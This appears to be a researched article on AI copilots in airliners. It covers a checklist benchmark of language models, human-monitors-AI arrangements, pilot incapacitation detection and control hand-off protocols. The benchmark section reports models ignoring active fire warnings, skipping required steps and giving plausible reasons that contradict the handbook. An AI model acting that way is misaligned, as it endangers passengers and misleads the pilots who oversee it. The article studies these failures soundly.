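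In two-thirds of the failed runs, the model achieved the critical result, such as a running engine, but left other required items undone. Models broke a safety constraint in 296 of the 2,628 runs, or 11 percent. The rate was 2.7 percent for GPT-5.6-sol and 0.5 percent for gemini-3.5-flash, which completed fewer tasks but was the safest of the twelve. Some errors were alarming, such as when qwen3.7-max read an active electrical fire warning and ended the run on its next turn. It also dismissed such a warning as left over from a fire that was already out.

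Yuan and colleagues reviewed 557 failed runs by four models to find out why the models failed. In 54 percent, the model was inconsistent, typically skipping without explanation a step it had carried out in another run of the same scenario. In 39 percent, it gave a reason that sounded sensible but contradicted the handbook. After an electrical fire, for instance, deepseek-v4-pro left the standby battery off because the fire procedure had included switching it off, although the handbook required it to be back on by then.

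These scores probably understate what an AI copilot could do with a checklist. The models worked from memory without the handbook text, which no airline would ask of a human crew, and newer models are likely to do better. An electronic checklist that won't close until every item is done would address the skipped steps. The plausible but wrong reasons are more worrying, because they might convince a pilot who asked for an explanation. The benchmark also leaves out the cross-check. The pilot flying says and does nothing after the first instruction, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would notice a captain's mistake.

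Trials with real pilots can test that. In September and October 2025, the German Aerospace Center put 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator with AIR-DA, an assistant that Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed in a European project called JARVIS. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes the design. Each pilot went through three situations, with and without the assistant. AIR-DA followed the radio and helped with clearances during taxi and takeoff, supported awareness and decisions in cruise, and helped prepare the arrival. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their decisions, and studied workload and trust. The article appeared before the results, so it provides no evidence that AIR-DA helps. But the comparison is the right kind, because each pilot serves as their own control.

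### The AI flies and the human monitors

Having the AI fly frees the human from the work that makes flying alone hard, but it leaves the human to monitor, a job with three known problems.

Vigilance is the ability to keep noticing rare events during a long watch. It tends to decline because almost every look at the instruments shows that nothing has changed, so pilots look less often and less carefully. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, cite evidence that people perform worse when they have too little to do as well as when they have too much. They also note that nobody can measure states like vigilance and boredom directly. A designer can test an AI monitor on thousands of recorded errors, but has no comparable way to find out how often a bored captain would miss one in the fifth hour of a flight.

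Mode confusion is harder to avoid when the AI changes modes. A captain who presses the wrong button can at least remember pressing something, but one whose AI copilot selects a new mode must notice the change on the display. This is a reason to have the AI announce every mode change, as human pilots do, and wait for the captain to acknowledge it.

The third problem is that pilots who rarely fly by hand get worse at it, and they need the skill most when the automation has failed. NASA's double generator failure removed the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the cues that guide a pilot along the approach path. Etherington and colleagues judged flight-path control on the approach marginal for every type of crew, and nearly all the crews came in about 20 knots too fast. One pilot flying alone forgot the flaps and touched down at 200 knots instead of about 140. That aircraft and one other ran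 off the side of the runway before the pilots steered them back on.

These results don't prove that skills had faded, because nobody had measured the same pilots years earlier. The pilots were also tired from hand-flying through turbulence, and some of their usual speed markers were missing. Still, all of them were current on the 737 and had as much practice as the job now gives. Pilots would get less practice if an AI routinely did the flying. Airlines could replace some of that practice with simulator sessions or scheduled manual flying, but that would use up part of the savings expected from reduced crews.

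### Are humans bad monitors?

Critics of having the machine fly while the human monitors often say that humans are bad at monitoring. In a speech reported in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026), Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State, argued that designers let the machine act and leave the human to watch for rare failures, a job that people do badly.

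Neogi and colleagues point out that the 1951 Fitts report calls humans poor *passive* monitors, which is a narrower claim than that they are poor monitors in general. How passive the monitoring is depends on the design. A captain who only watches a screen is passive, but monitoring can also include working out the fuel independently, predicting when the descent should start and comparing the prediction with the AI's plan, which gives the captain a reason to keep looking.

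Today's two-pilot crews offer some support for the narrower claim. The pilot monitoring handles the radio, checklists and callouts, and is often useful. In the experiment, monitoring pilots coached their colleagues down the approach after the generators failed. Single pilots, who had no coach, flew the most variable approaches, but the differences in tracking the glide path were not statistically significant. The experiment also compared having a monitor with having none, so it can't show how much better an active monitor is than a passive one.

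The Penn State delivery-drone simulations, which came from Pritchett's own group, also complicate the claim. The software agents could not get bored, but they sometimes missed the failing battery. Their detection and false-alarm rates depended on which agent held which information and when the check took place. Replacing a human monitor with a machine therefore addresses boredom, which is only one cause of missed errors.

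Neogi and colleagues conclude that checks are the first thing to go when work piles up, because people soon notice if an agent puts off its own task but not if it skips a check and nothing is wrong. Airlines already counter this by requiring pilots to make certain checks aloud at set moments. An AI that is flying could likewise pause at fixed points, such as before a descent, until its human monitor has confirmed the altitude from the original clearance. Some checks can't wait for a convenient moment, so each agent must also be able to interrupt the other.

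A Georgia Tech experiment shows what can happen when a design relies on the human to catch every danger. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024), in *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews*, put people who were not pilots in a simulator with an automated pilot on a maritime surveillance mission. In one version the automated pilot flew from waypoint to waypoint, and the operator had to step in to keep it away from enemy ships that would damage the aircraft. In the other, it avoided the ships by itself using a control barrier function, a mathematical limit on what the controller may command. In a simple form, if *h* is the distance left before the aircraft enters a ship's danger zone, the rule is

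closing speed ≤ α*h*,

where α is a constant that the designer picks. The aircraft may approach quickly from far away, but the permitted closing speed shrinks to zero at the edge of the zone.

With automatic avoidance, the aircraft suffered less damage and the teams performed more predictably, but missions took longer. In slides on the research, Agbeyibor (2024) reports that participants liked getting help with the danger zones while keeping full authority over navigation, and that this let them concentrate on longer-term planning. Agbeyibor also acknowledges that the participants were demographically unbalanced and that the experimental design limited the comparison between versions. A patrol aircraft with a non-pilot operator differs greatly from an airliner, but the division of work seems transferable. The machine guards against hazards it can calculate continuously, and the human stays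 involved by deciding the route.

### What a cross-check is worth

A short calculation helps to compare the two arrangements. Suppose the pilot flying, human or machine, makes an error in a share *p* of its actions. The monitor can't see a share *c* of those errors, because both agents rely on the same faulty data. Of the errors it could see, it misses a share *m*. The share of actions that end in an uncaught error is then

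*p*(*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*).

All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Arrangement | *p* | *c* | *m* | Uncaught errors per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human flies, no monitor | 0.01 | – | – | 100 |
| Human flies, AI monitors with independent data | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Human flies, AI monitors with some shared data | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 28 |
| Same, but the AI misses a tenth as many visible errors | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20.8 |
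| Same as the third row, but with less shared data | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 14.5 |
| AI flies, inattentive human monitors | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 13.6 |

Sharing a fifth of the blind spots nearly triples the uncaught errors, from 10 to 28 (a share of 0.001 rising to 0.0028). Making the monitor ten times better at spotting errors barely helps, because it could never have seen 20 of the 28. Giving it separate sources of information helps more. Spending on a second fuel sensor or an independent feed of the controller's instructions may therefore improve safety more than spending on a cleverer model.

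Crew members can miss the same problem because they share a gap in knowledge, not only because they rely on the same sensors. In NASA's crews, neither pilot knew a particular fact about the air-conditioning units. Language models can also share misconceptions. In four of AeroCopilotBench's twelve scenarios, at least three of the four models studied gave the same kind of wrong reason for departing from the handbook. GPT-5.6-sol, which was not among those four, succeeded in only 40 percent of its runs on tasks from these scenarios, compared with 80 percent on a comparison set. Adding a second language model to check the first might do little to catch such errors. A human and an AI have learned in different ways, so they may share fewer misconceptions than two humans or two AIs. This is one of the better arguments for a mixed crew.

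The last row of the table shows that a weak monitor is not enough reason to reject an arrangement. The human in that row misses 60 percent of visible errors, but the AI makes so few errors that the total is still lower than in the third row. The advantage disappears if the AI's error rate rises above about 41 in 10,000. No published figure establishes the error rate of an AI acting as pilot flying on an airliner. The formula also counts every error equally, although one undetected descent error near a mountain matters more than many wrong radio frequencies.

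False alarms can undo much of the benefit when the AI monitors. If the AI in the third row also objected to 5 percent of correct actions, it would raise 495 false alarms and 72 real ones in 10,000 actions, so about one alarm in eight would be real. If the pilot got used to false alarms and dismissed 30 percent of the real ones, uncaught errors would rise from 28 to about 50. Complacency, which Causse and colleagues note as a risk with HARVIS, can also reduce the benefit. A pilot who makes more errors because they rely on the AI to catch them raises *p*.

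### Which arrangement suits which phase

Takeoff is better suited to a human flying and an AI monitoring. The pilot has seconds to decide whether to stop and is mostly looking outside, so an AI that watches airspeed and engine readings covers what the pilot is least likely to see. If the AI were flying, a human monitor would have hardly any time to understand and correct its mistake.

Cruise is the phase best suited to letting the AI fly, because changes are slow, the machine can calculate most of them, and a human who notices a problem late often still has minutes to act. Vigilance also suffers most in cruise, so the captain should keep the decisions about route, weather and diversion and make regular checks using separate data. The AI has to monitor the captain too, since the captain may fall asleep.

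Descent and approach bring frequent new clearances and mode changes. Here it makes sense for the human to choose the path while an autopilot holds it and an AI checks each entry and calls for a go-around if the approach goes wrong. HARVIS provides some evidence for this, though from only seven pilots. Landing in thick fog is an exception, because airliners at suitably equipped airports already land automatically while the pilots monitor, and monitoring for a few minutes with set callouts does not strain vigilance much.

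After a failure, who should fly and who should monitor depends on what still works. In NASA's hydraulic leak scenario, one first officer flying alone let the aircraft follow its path without an autopilot while working on the checklists. The aircraft descended 12,000 feet in almost ten minutes before the pilot reached a note that the second autopilot was available. "Had nobody to fly the airplane or monitor the systems," the pilot said afterwards. An AI copilot could have offered to fly in the first few seconds. If both generators failed, the human would have to fly, and an AI copilot could help with the checklist only if its designers had connected it to the emergency power supply.

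The best arrangement therefore changes during a flight, but each change takes time and can lead to missed steps. When resting pilots returned after the drive shaft failure, the briefing took about 20 seconds. After the hydraulic leak, one first officer didn't tell the returning captain where to start in the checklist. The captain assumed the earlier steps were done, and nobody switched off the overheating pumps. The same could happen between a human and an AI if each believed the other had finished a task.

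Swapping roles is worthwhile only if the new arrangement lasts long enough to prevent more errors than the swaps cause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that letting the AI fly prevents one uncaught error in every 1,000 hours, and that one swap in 2,000 causes an error. Handing over and later taking back requires two swaps, which cause an average of 0.001 errors, and the AI has to fly for an hour to prevent that many. On those figures, swapping reduces errors on a six-hour cruise but increases them on a 20-minute descent. During an emergency, it is usually better to leave the roles alone, unless the pilot flying can't cope or the other agent can take over the flying at once and free the human to deal with the fault.

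## Detecting that a pilot can no longer fly

A pilot who faints can't hand over control, and one who is confused may see no reason to. When the other pilot is asleep or not aboard, a system has to decide when the pilot flying must no longer have control.

### Obvious, subtle and deliberate

*Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024), a study for EASA, classifies incapacitation by how much the pilot can still do and how easily others can see the problem. An epileptic seizure is total and obvious. Food poisoning is usually obvious but partial, and the pilot can report it. Subtle incapacitation slows a pilot's reactions and weakens their judgement. Its causes include fatigue, mild depression and hypoxia (a shortage of oxygen).

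Pilots can't be relied on to report subtle incapacitation. Woodruff, Thatcher and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of operator state monitoring system development in aviation*, cite an experiment in which pilots with too little oxygen reported no symptoms for about eight minutes, although their blood oxygen had fallen and their heart rate had risen within two or three minutes.

Deliberate harm is a different problem, because the pilot is able to fly and chooses to crash. On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit during cruise. The copilot locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The copilot worked the controls correctly throughout. He ignored radio calls, so a system that required a response might have raised an alarm. But another pilot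 with the same intention could have responded.

Roelen and colleagues surveyed pilots about incapacitation through European airlines and unions in late 2023 and analysed 6,300 responses. Of the 4,161 pilots who described a type of incapacitation clearly enough to classify, 39 percent mentioned fatigue, 28 percent gastroenteritis, 14 percent infectious disease, and 10 percent ear, nose or throat trouble. These figures count the pilots who mentioned each problem, so they don't measure how often it happened. Many respondents had fallen asleep at the controls or seen a colleague do so. Roelen and colleagues conclude that a detector for eMCO must cover severe fatigue, which regulators usually treat separately from incapacitation.

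### The standard set by a second pilot

In a two-pilot crew, two unanswered challenges are a warning sign, and one is enough if the aircraft has also strayed significantly from its normal flight profile. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, cited by Roelen and colleagues, detection took 30 seconds to 4 minutes, averaging 1.5 minutes. Rutten and colleagues say an eMCO detector should match that average.

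Besides responding quickly, a second pilot can ask a pale or silent colleague how they feel, which causes almost no disruption if the colleague is fine. The survey suggests that pilots do this often, asking a colleague about fatigue once every 172 flight hours on average and about a medical problem once every 909. A machine would be useless if it raised a full emergency that often.

A second pilot also limits the harm when one pilot is incapacitated. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found 98 occurrences of medical or physiological incapacitation in its records. Ten were fatal accidents, all involving a single pilot. Some of the 98 occurred in private flying, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of crew size. A second pilot doesn't protect against a cause that affects both, as in 2005, when hypoxia incapacitated the crew of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 and the aircraft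 crashed.

### Signals and how they fail in cruise

The simplest signal is whether the pilot is using the controls. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor tracks use of the autopilot panel, the flight computer's keypads, the display controls and the microphone switches. If the pilot uses none of them for a set time, it displays the message "PILOT RESPONSE". Airbus was developing a similar device in the early 2000s, but a study of 28 flights found that pilot inputs alone were not enough to detect fatigue reliably.

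A healthy pilot in cruise may have no need to touch the controls, so a timer that detects inactivity can raise false alarms. Suppose an alert pilot uses a monitored switch at random intervals, every ten minutes on average. A 90-second timer would run out before the next touch 86 percent of the time. Limiting false alarms to one gap in 1,000 would require a 69-minute timer, and the pilot would still get a false alarm about every 170 hours. Software that looks for illogical inputs also depends on the pilot doing something, so it would miss a confused pilot who does nothing.

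Eye closure works better for detecting drowsiness. A camera can measure how long and how often the pilot blinks, and the share of time the eyelids are mostly shut. Sunglasses, changing light, drooping eyelids and a turned head all interfere with these measurements. Eye closure also can't identify a pilot who is confused but has their eyes wide open. Drowsiness is still worth detecting because in the eMCO simulator trials that Rutten and colleagues describe, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo segment, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

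Sensors for the heart, breathing or brain could catch a medical event sooner, but the accurate ones are intrusive. Chest electrodes give the best heart signal, but talking or moving can disturb even that. Wristbands are more comfortable but less accurate. Woodruff and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that a heart rate below 30 or above 200 beats a minute might indicate incapacitation, and one below 50 or above 130 impairment. But a difficult approach also raises a healthy pilot's heart rate, and resting rates differ from person to person. In 18 studies of tired drivers, detection based on variations in heart rhythm was 44 to 100 percent accurate. Most such results in aviation come from simulators, because there are few labelled recordings of pilots becoming impaired in flight. European privacy law or pilots' refusal may also rule these sensors out.

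A prompt avoids the problem of the quiet cockpit by giving the pilot something to do. Train drivers have long had a "dead man's switch", which sounds a warning and then brakes the train if the driver doesn't operate it regularly. If the prompts come at fixed intervals and the pilot has 30 seconds to answer, the average delay in detecting a sudden collapse is

half the interval + 30 seconds.

Matching the second pilot's 90 seconds would require a prompt every two minutes, or 75 in a 150-minute solo segment. Prompts that frequent would be very annoying, and people learn to answer them without thinking. Roelen and colleagues also cite strain injuries from repeated use of the switch, and the 2003 Waterfall rail accident in Australia, in which a foot pedal stayed down although the driver was incapacitated.

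Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, which would also relieve the pilot's boredom. They would find a sudden collapse after 7.5 minutes on average, five times as long as the second pilot took in 1971. They might also miss subtle incapacitation, especially if they ask the same questions on each visit. Many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

Roelen and colleagues conclude that no single instrument can measure every aspect of incapacitation and recommend combining vital signs with pilot activity. The combined measures should fail for different reasons. For example, sunglasses block a camera's view of the pilot's eyes but don't stop the pilot from answering a prompt. If a pilot answers prompts while half asleep, the camera may still pick up drooping eyelids. However, Rutten and colleagues judged in 2025 that the available equipment did not detect incapacitation as well as a human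 colleague, especially when it was partial or subtle.

### Rare events and false alarms

The acceptable false alarm rate for a detector depends on how often pilots become incapacitated. *The annual incapacitation rate of commercial pilots* (Evans and Radcliffe, 2012) gives a widely used figure of 0.25 percent a year, based on 40 incapacitations among 16,145 British professional pilots in one year. If a pilot flies 800 hours a year, that seems to be about 3 per million flying hours. A detector with one false alarm per 10,000 hours would produce 100 in a million hours, or roughly 30 for each real case.

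But that calculation misuses the figure, because Evans and Radcliffe counted heart attacks, strokes and other events at any time, on or off duty. Spread over all 8,760 hours of the year, the 40 cases give a rate of about 0.3 per million hours. In their tables, only three of the 40 happened in flight while the pilot was working as crew, and two of those were panic attacks in the same person. Three cases in about 13 million flying hours gives 0.23 per million, close to the corrected figure. Evans and Radcliffe call their rate a minimum, since some short episodes went unreported.

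In the United States, an FAA study of airline pilots found 0.58 in-flight medical events per million hours, of which about 0.45 were incapacitations and the rest milder impairments. Pilots in the European survey reported taking control because of a colleague's total incapacitation once in 10,000 hours on average, more than 200 times the American rate of incapacitation, and because of subtle incapacitation once in 1,667 hours. The questionnaire did not define subtle incapacitation, and the unions that helped distribute it oppose eMCO. Some pilots gave extreme answers that raised the averages. Pilots also seem to have counted colleagues who were asleep, which medical reports leave out.

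The table assumes a detector that catches every real case and gives one false alarm in 10,000 hours.

| What counts as a real case | Real cases per million hours | False alarms per real case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% a year, wrongly spread over 800 flying hours | 3.1 | 32 |
| 0.25% a year, spread over all 8,760 hours | 0.29 | 350 |
| In-flight incapacitations of US airline pilots | 0.45 | 220 |
| Takeovers for subtle incapacitation, from the European survey | 600 | 0.17 |

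A detector that looks only for medical collapse will raise hundreds of false alarms for each real one. If it also looks for drowsiness and confusion, most alarms may be real, and about half would be even if the survey exaggerated the rate sixfold. The same detector can therefore be reliable enough to wake a drowsy pilot but far too unreliable to take control of the aircraft from a pilot.

The definition also matters for certification. Roelen and colleagues argue that regulators should treat a failure to detect incapacitation as a "major" failure, which may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. If that limit applies to undetected cases and only medical collapse counts, an aircraft with no detector would meet the limit, because collapse is rarer than once in 100,000 hours. If the survey's subtle cases count, the detector could miss at most one case in 60.

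Under the "1% rule", regulators accept an airline pilot whose risk of incapacitation is up to 1 percent a year, or about one in a million hours, because they assume that a second pilot cuts the danger by a factor of 1,000. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* that eMCO would therefore need a new way of assessing medical risk. Stricter screening can't solve the whole problem, because half or more of in-flight incapacitations come from things like stomach upsets and blocked ears, which no routine examination predicts. Roelen and colleagues also say that examiners miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems because pilots fear losing their licences.

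### From a prompt to an automatic landing

The usual way to limit the harm from false alarms is to start with a mild response and escalate only if the pilot doesn't recover. The first stage is a prompt, such as a light the pilot must cancel. If the pilot doesn't cancel it, a loud alarm sounds. Next, the system takes over some tasks and, under eMCO, also wakes the resting pilot. As a last resort, it lands the aircraft automatically.

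Each stage filters out some of the false alarms from the one before. Suppose the detector wrongly suspects a healthy pilot once in 10,000 hours, and healthy pilots answer 99 of 100 prompts in time. Wrong suspicions then reach the next stage once in a million hours, which is still about twice as often as real medical incapacitations. A second prompt would reduce them another hundredfold, but only if the reasons for missing the two prompts were unrelated. A pilot busy with smoke in the cockpit might miss both. Three prompts of 30 seconds each would also use up the whole 90 seconds.

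DARWIN, a European project led by Honeywell, has tested a system of this kind in flight. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *DARWIN* describes a monitor that estimates the pilot's workload and detects drowsiness, sleep and incapacitation, and a second layer of software that divides tasks between the pilot and a set of digital assistants. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025) reports that four test pilots made four flights in a four-seat Pipistrel Panthera near Gorizia, Italy, in May 2025. When the pilots acted drowsy, the system gave several levels of alert and took over tasks. When they acted incapacitated, it began emergency landing procedures. It also suggested diversions and contacted air traffic control during a simulated passenger illness.

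The announcement calls the trials successful but does not give detection times or the number of false alarms or missed cases. Four flights were also too few to measure a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 hours. The pilots were acting, so the trials could show that the stages follow one another in a real aircraft, but not that the sensors would recognise a pilot who was really falling asleep.

For small aircraft, the last stage already exists in Garmin's emergency Autoland, which can start by itself when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. It chooses an airport, flies there, radios air traffic control, lands and stops on the runway. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* describes the system's first use in a real emergency, on 20 December 2025, in a 1984 Beechcraft King Air B200 fitted with it that February.

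A King Air had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers when the cabin lost pressure. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that this happened at 23,000 feet and that Autoland activated automatically. The pilots put on oxygen masks and, because the flying conditions were complex, chose to watch the system rather than switch it off. It landed them safely near Denver. Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado* reports that the automated radio calls announced "pilot incapacitation", but the operator later said that neither pilot was incapacitated. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* initially repeated the mistake and then corrected it.

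Autoland has landed an aircraft in a real emergency, but on that flight its detection that the pilots could no longer fly was a false alarm. The false alarm did no harm because the landing went well and the pilots could have taken back control at any time.

An airliner in mid-ocean may be hours from a runway, so waking the resting pilot is more useful than an immediate landing. Until that pilot can take over, the aircraft has to operate without human help. Roelen and colleagues say this would require an autopilot that keeps working through system failures and can descend after a loss of cabin pressure, avoid other aircraft and put out an engine fire.

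### Who has the final say

The King Air's pilots could overrule the machine, but if every aircraft allowed this, some dangerous pilots could do so too. A pilot short of oxygen may feel fine and switch off the system meant to save the flight. According to Roelen and colleagues, a subtly incapacitated pilot may deny that anything is wrong, even to another crew member. An unconscious pilot may slump onto the controls. These are arguments for a lock-out, in which the machine stops accepting the pilot's commands.

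The argument against it is that the machine may be wrong. Woodruff and colleagues warn that an unnecessary emergency response can itself create a hazard. A healthy pilot locked out by a faulty sensor could do nothing about a problem the software didn't recognise, yet would still be responsible for the flight. DARWIN's stated aim is that the pilot "always stays in the loop and in charge". That is easy to reconcile with an automatic landing when the pilot is unconscious, but it leaves open what should happen when a confused pilot is awake and refuses to give up control.

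A lock-out improves safety only if

crashes it prevents > wrongful lock-outs × chance that each one causes a crash.

Suppose a system wrongly locks pilots out of the controls once in every million flight hours, and one in 50 of these lock-outs ends in a crash. The system would then cause one crash every 50 million hours, so it would have to prevent crashes more often than that to improve safety. The world's airlines fly more than 50 million hours a year, and deliberate crashes are usually years apart, so preventing them could not justify such an unreliable system. It would need far fewer false activations, or a way for healthy pilots to get control back.

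Designers can also block a dangerous action without removing the pilot. F-16 and F-35 fighters already have automatic ground collision avoidance, and the US Air Force has tested it for transports and bombers, which can't manoeuvre as sharply. A similar system on an airliner could prevent a pilot from flying into a mountain without having to determine whether the pilot was ill, mistaken or malicious. It would need exceptions, because a pilot who has lost all engines may have to land in a field or on a river, and a determined pilot might exploit those exceptions.

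Under eMCO, the resting pilot is another safeguard because they can judge whether the machine is right. A lock-out could last only until that pilot arrives and confirms or cancels it. This requires a cockpit door that keeps out hijackers but that the pilot flying can't hold shut against a colleague. The Germanwings copilot needed about ten minutes alone behind a locked door to crash the aircraft, and an eMCO segment would leave one pilot alone for at least two hours. In SiPO, the second opinion would have to come from the ground, so the lock-out would be only as dependable as the data link.

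## Designing the hand-off step by step

Once a pilot or a system decides to transfer control, the hand-off must not leave a moment when nobody is flying or when two agents are. The short spoken exchange that human pilots use is a good starting point, but a hand-off between a human and an AI needs more steps.

### The exchange human pilots use

The FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) recommends a three-step routine for handing over control to all pilots, especially students and instructors, because misunderstandings over who had control had caused numerous accidents. The instructor says, "You have the flight controls." The student answers, "I have the flight controls." The instructor repeats, "You have the flight controls," and checks visually that the student has them.

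The first sentence is an offer. Without it, an instructor might let go while the student was looking at a map. Whoever is giving up the controls keeps flying until the other person accepts, so the aircraft is never without a pilot. After the student answers, the instructor repeats the first sentence to confirm that they heard the answer and have let go. Otherwise, the student might wonder whether the instructor was still pushing on the other set of controls. The instructor then looks to check that the student has actually taken hold.

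The wording of the hand-off should also be unambiguous. Navy Flight Manuals' *Assuming Control of the Aircraft*, a US Navy training text, lets either pilot start the exchange but requires the word "controls" and forbids vaguer words such as "it". A pilot who says "I've got it" might mean the radio call.

As in an airline cockpit, an instructor can take over in an emergency without waiting for an offer. The instructor takes the controls from the student and calmly announces, "I have the flight controls." The FAA warns instructors not to let the student keep hold of the controls, because anxious students can be very strong.

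### The same exchange with an AI

Designers can't assume that a human and an AI will understand each other as well as two pilots sitting side by side, so they have to make the checks separate steps in the hand-off.

The table presents the steps as a state machine, which lists the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to the next. The time limits are invented and assume about a minute is available for the hand-off.

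| State | Who controls the flight path | What ends the state | Time limit | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady flight | Current controller | A trigger, such as lost data or a request | None | – |
| Offer | Current controller | The receiver answers | 5 s | Louder alert, then fallback |
| Readiness check | Current controller | The receiver shows they know what the aircraft is doing | 10 s | Fallback |
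| Briefing | Current controller | The receiver accepts, by voice and by pressing a button | 20 s | Fallback |
| Transfer | Current controller until the switch moves, then the new one | The switch moves and both agents see that it has | 1 s | The switch goes back |
| Confirmation | New controller | The former controller says "You have control", and the new one makes a first input | 3 s | Alarm, then fallback |
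| Watch | New controller | The flight has been stable for the whole period | 60 s | Watch again, or make a new offer |
| Fallback | Current controller in a simpler mode, or a separate basic autopilot | Someone accepts control, or the lost data return | As long as the mode stays safe | The next safest option, such as an automatic landing |

Choosing what triggers a hand-off partly means accounting for the delay and effort of coordinating it. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) reviews rules for transferring control that weigh these against the quality of each agent's decisions. An early offer gives the receiver more time. In the eMCO simulator trials that Rutten and colleagues draw on, some pilots flying alone called their colleague back early when a passenger fell ill, and they had a lower workload than those who waited. But an AI that offered control at every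 brief change in a sensor reading would train its pilot to ignore the offers.

The readiness check should require more than a yes, since people can answer a prompt while half asleep. A pilot could read out the aircraft's pitch (the angle of its nose above the horizon) and its engine power. This takes about three seconds, and a pilot who gets either one wrong isn't ready.

During the watch, the former controller becomes the pilot monitoring, because whoever has just taken control is most likely to make mistakes in the first minute, when they know least about the situation. The FAA tells instructors to guard the controls at all times for the same reason.

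The same states work when a pilot gives control to an AI. The readiness check is a self-test of the AI's sensors, and the briefing has to include what the AI can't sense, such as a promise the pilot has just made to an air traffic controller. Before the pilot gives up control, the AI should read back its understanding, including the height, heading and speed it is about to fly.

### Four rules

The table follows four rules:

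1. Exactly one agent controls the flight path.
2. Both agents agree which one it is.
3. No agent releases control until the other has accepted it.
4. Every wait has a time limit and a fallback state.

To guarantee a single controller, designers can put one switch in the flight control computers that selects whose commands reach the control surfaces. *Flip-Team* (2026), a mathematical model of humans and machines taking over from each other, also assumes that exactly one side has control at each instant.

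Agreement is harder to guarantee, because there is always a delay between the switch moving and both agents noticing. The designer can keep this delay short and show both agents the switch's position, so that neither has to rely on remembering what was said. If one agent is on the ground, a lost message can make the delay considerably longer.

The AI must keep flying until the pilot accepts control, even though it usually offers control because something has gone wrong. It therefore needs a simpler way to fly that doesn't depend on whatever has failed. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) includes one controller stopping before the other starts among the orderings that a hazard analysis should examine.

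Time limits are only useful if the fallback is safe. An aircraft can't stop at the roadside as a car can, so its fallback state is temporary and needs its own time limit and a defined next state. The system should also report an unanswered offer to whatever is monitoring the pilot for incapacitation.

### Refusing, overriding and sharing control

A pilot may have good reason to refuse control, such as fighting a fire or not yet understanding what the aircraft is doing. The pilot should be able to say "not yet", and the AI should then stay in its fallback mode and state how long it can continue. The AI should also be able to refuse control. If it has no reliable airspeed, it's better to say so when the pilot offers control than to accept and give up a minute later.

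An override is a transfer of control without the other side's consent. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) gives this right only to the human, who can take control from the machine without its agreement, while the machine can take control only if both agree. In the model, the human intervenes when the benefit of human control passes a threshold inversely proportional to how inclined that person is to intervene. A pilot one-third as inclined to intervene would wait until the benefit was three times as large. So a right to override gives little protection if the pilot has stopped paying attention.

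When a pilot overrides the autopilot, it has to disconnect completely. In September 1999 a Greek government Falcon 900B pitched violently in flight, killing seven passengers. According to AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006), a part that gives the pilot a feel for the pitch controls had failed, and the upset began when the pilot pulled on the control column before disconnecting the autopilot. The accident helped prompt the FAA to revise its autopilot standards. Airbus sidesticks address the problem by locking in the neutral position while the autopilot is flying. According to the documentation of FlyByWire Simulations, a flight-simulator project, a hard enough push unlocks the stick, disconnects the autopilot and sets off an alert. But an unconscious pilot who slumps onto the stick could also disconnect the autopilot.

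Two people can also end up on the controls at once. *Dual inputs*, a safety article from BEA, France's air accident investigator, describes three cases in which a captain who was monitoring instinctively intervened. In one, on an approach to Paris in 2022, both pilots of a Boeing 777 moved the controls for 53 seconds, sometimes in opposite directions. In another, over Australia in 2014, the captain of an ATR 72 took hold of the controls without saying so. The copilot unknowingly pushed the other way, and the manoeuvre damaged the tail and injured a cabin crew member. One airline found dual inputs on about one in 2,500 of its Boeing 777 flights in 2022, and its pilots reported them at a similar rate on its Airbus fleet. Most of those on the 777s were brief corrections at takeoff or landing. But BEA calls the spoken callout "fragile" under stress. The ATSB (2019) said dual inputs were likely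 to continue and asked EASA to review its design standard.

AviationPros' *Fly-by-wire Primer* explains that Airbus flight computers normally add the two pilots' stick inputs together. A pilot can take sole control by pressing and holding a button, and after 30 seconds can lock out the other stick. If both pilots press their buttons, the last one to do so gets control.

Adding the pilot's and the AI's inputs together is dangerous because opposite commands cancel out. If the pilot steers left around a storm and the AI steers right, the aircraft flies straight into it. Giving control to whoever pressed the button last is worse, because a machine can always press again faster than a human. It seems better to give the button only to the pilot, and to let an AI take over without being asked only through the separate, slower process for an incapacitated pilot. For a business jet whose two sidesticks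 are not linked, the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2015) require that either pilot can safely override the other and that the cockpit shows the status of the sticks clearly. With an AI on board, that display would also have to cover the AI.

In a partial transfer, the pilot takes over some of the flying and the machine keeps the rest. Airline pilots do this routinely, for instance when they fly by hand while the automatic throttle controls the speed. The rule of one controller then applies separately to each thing being controlled.

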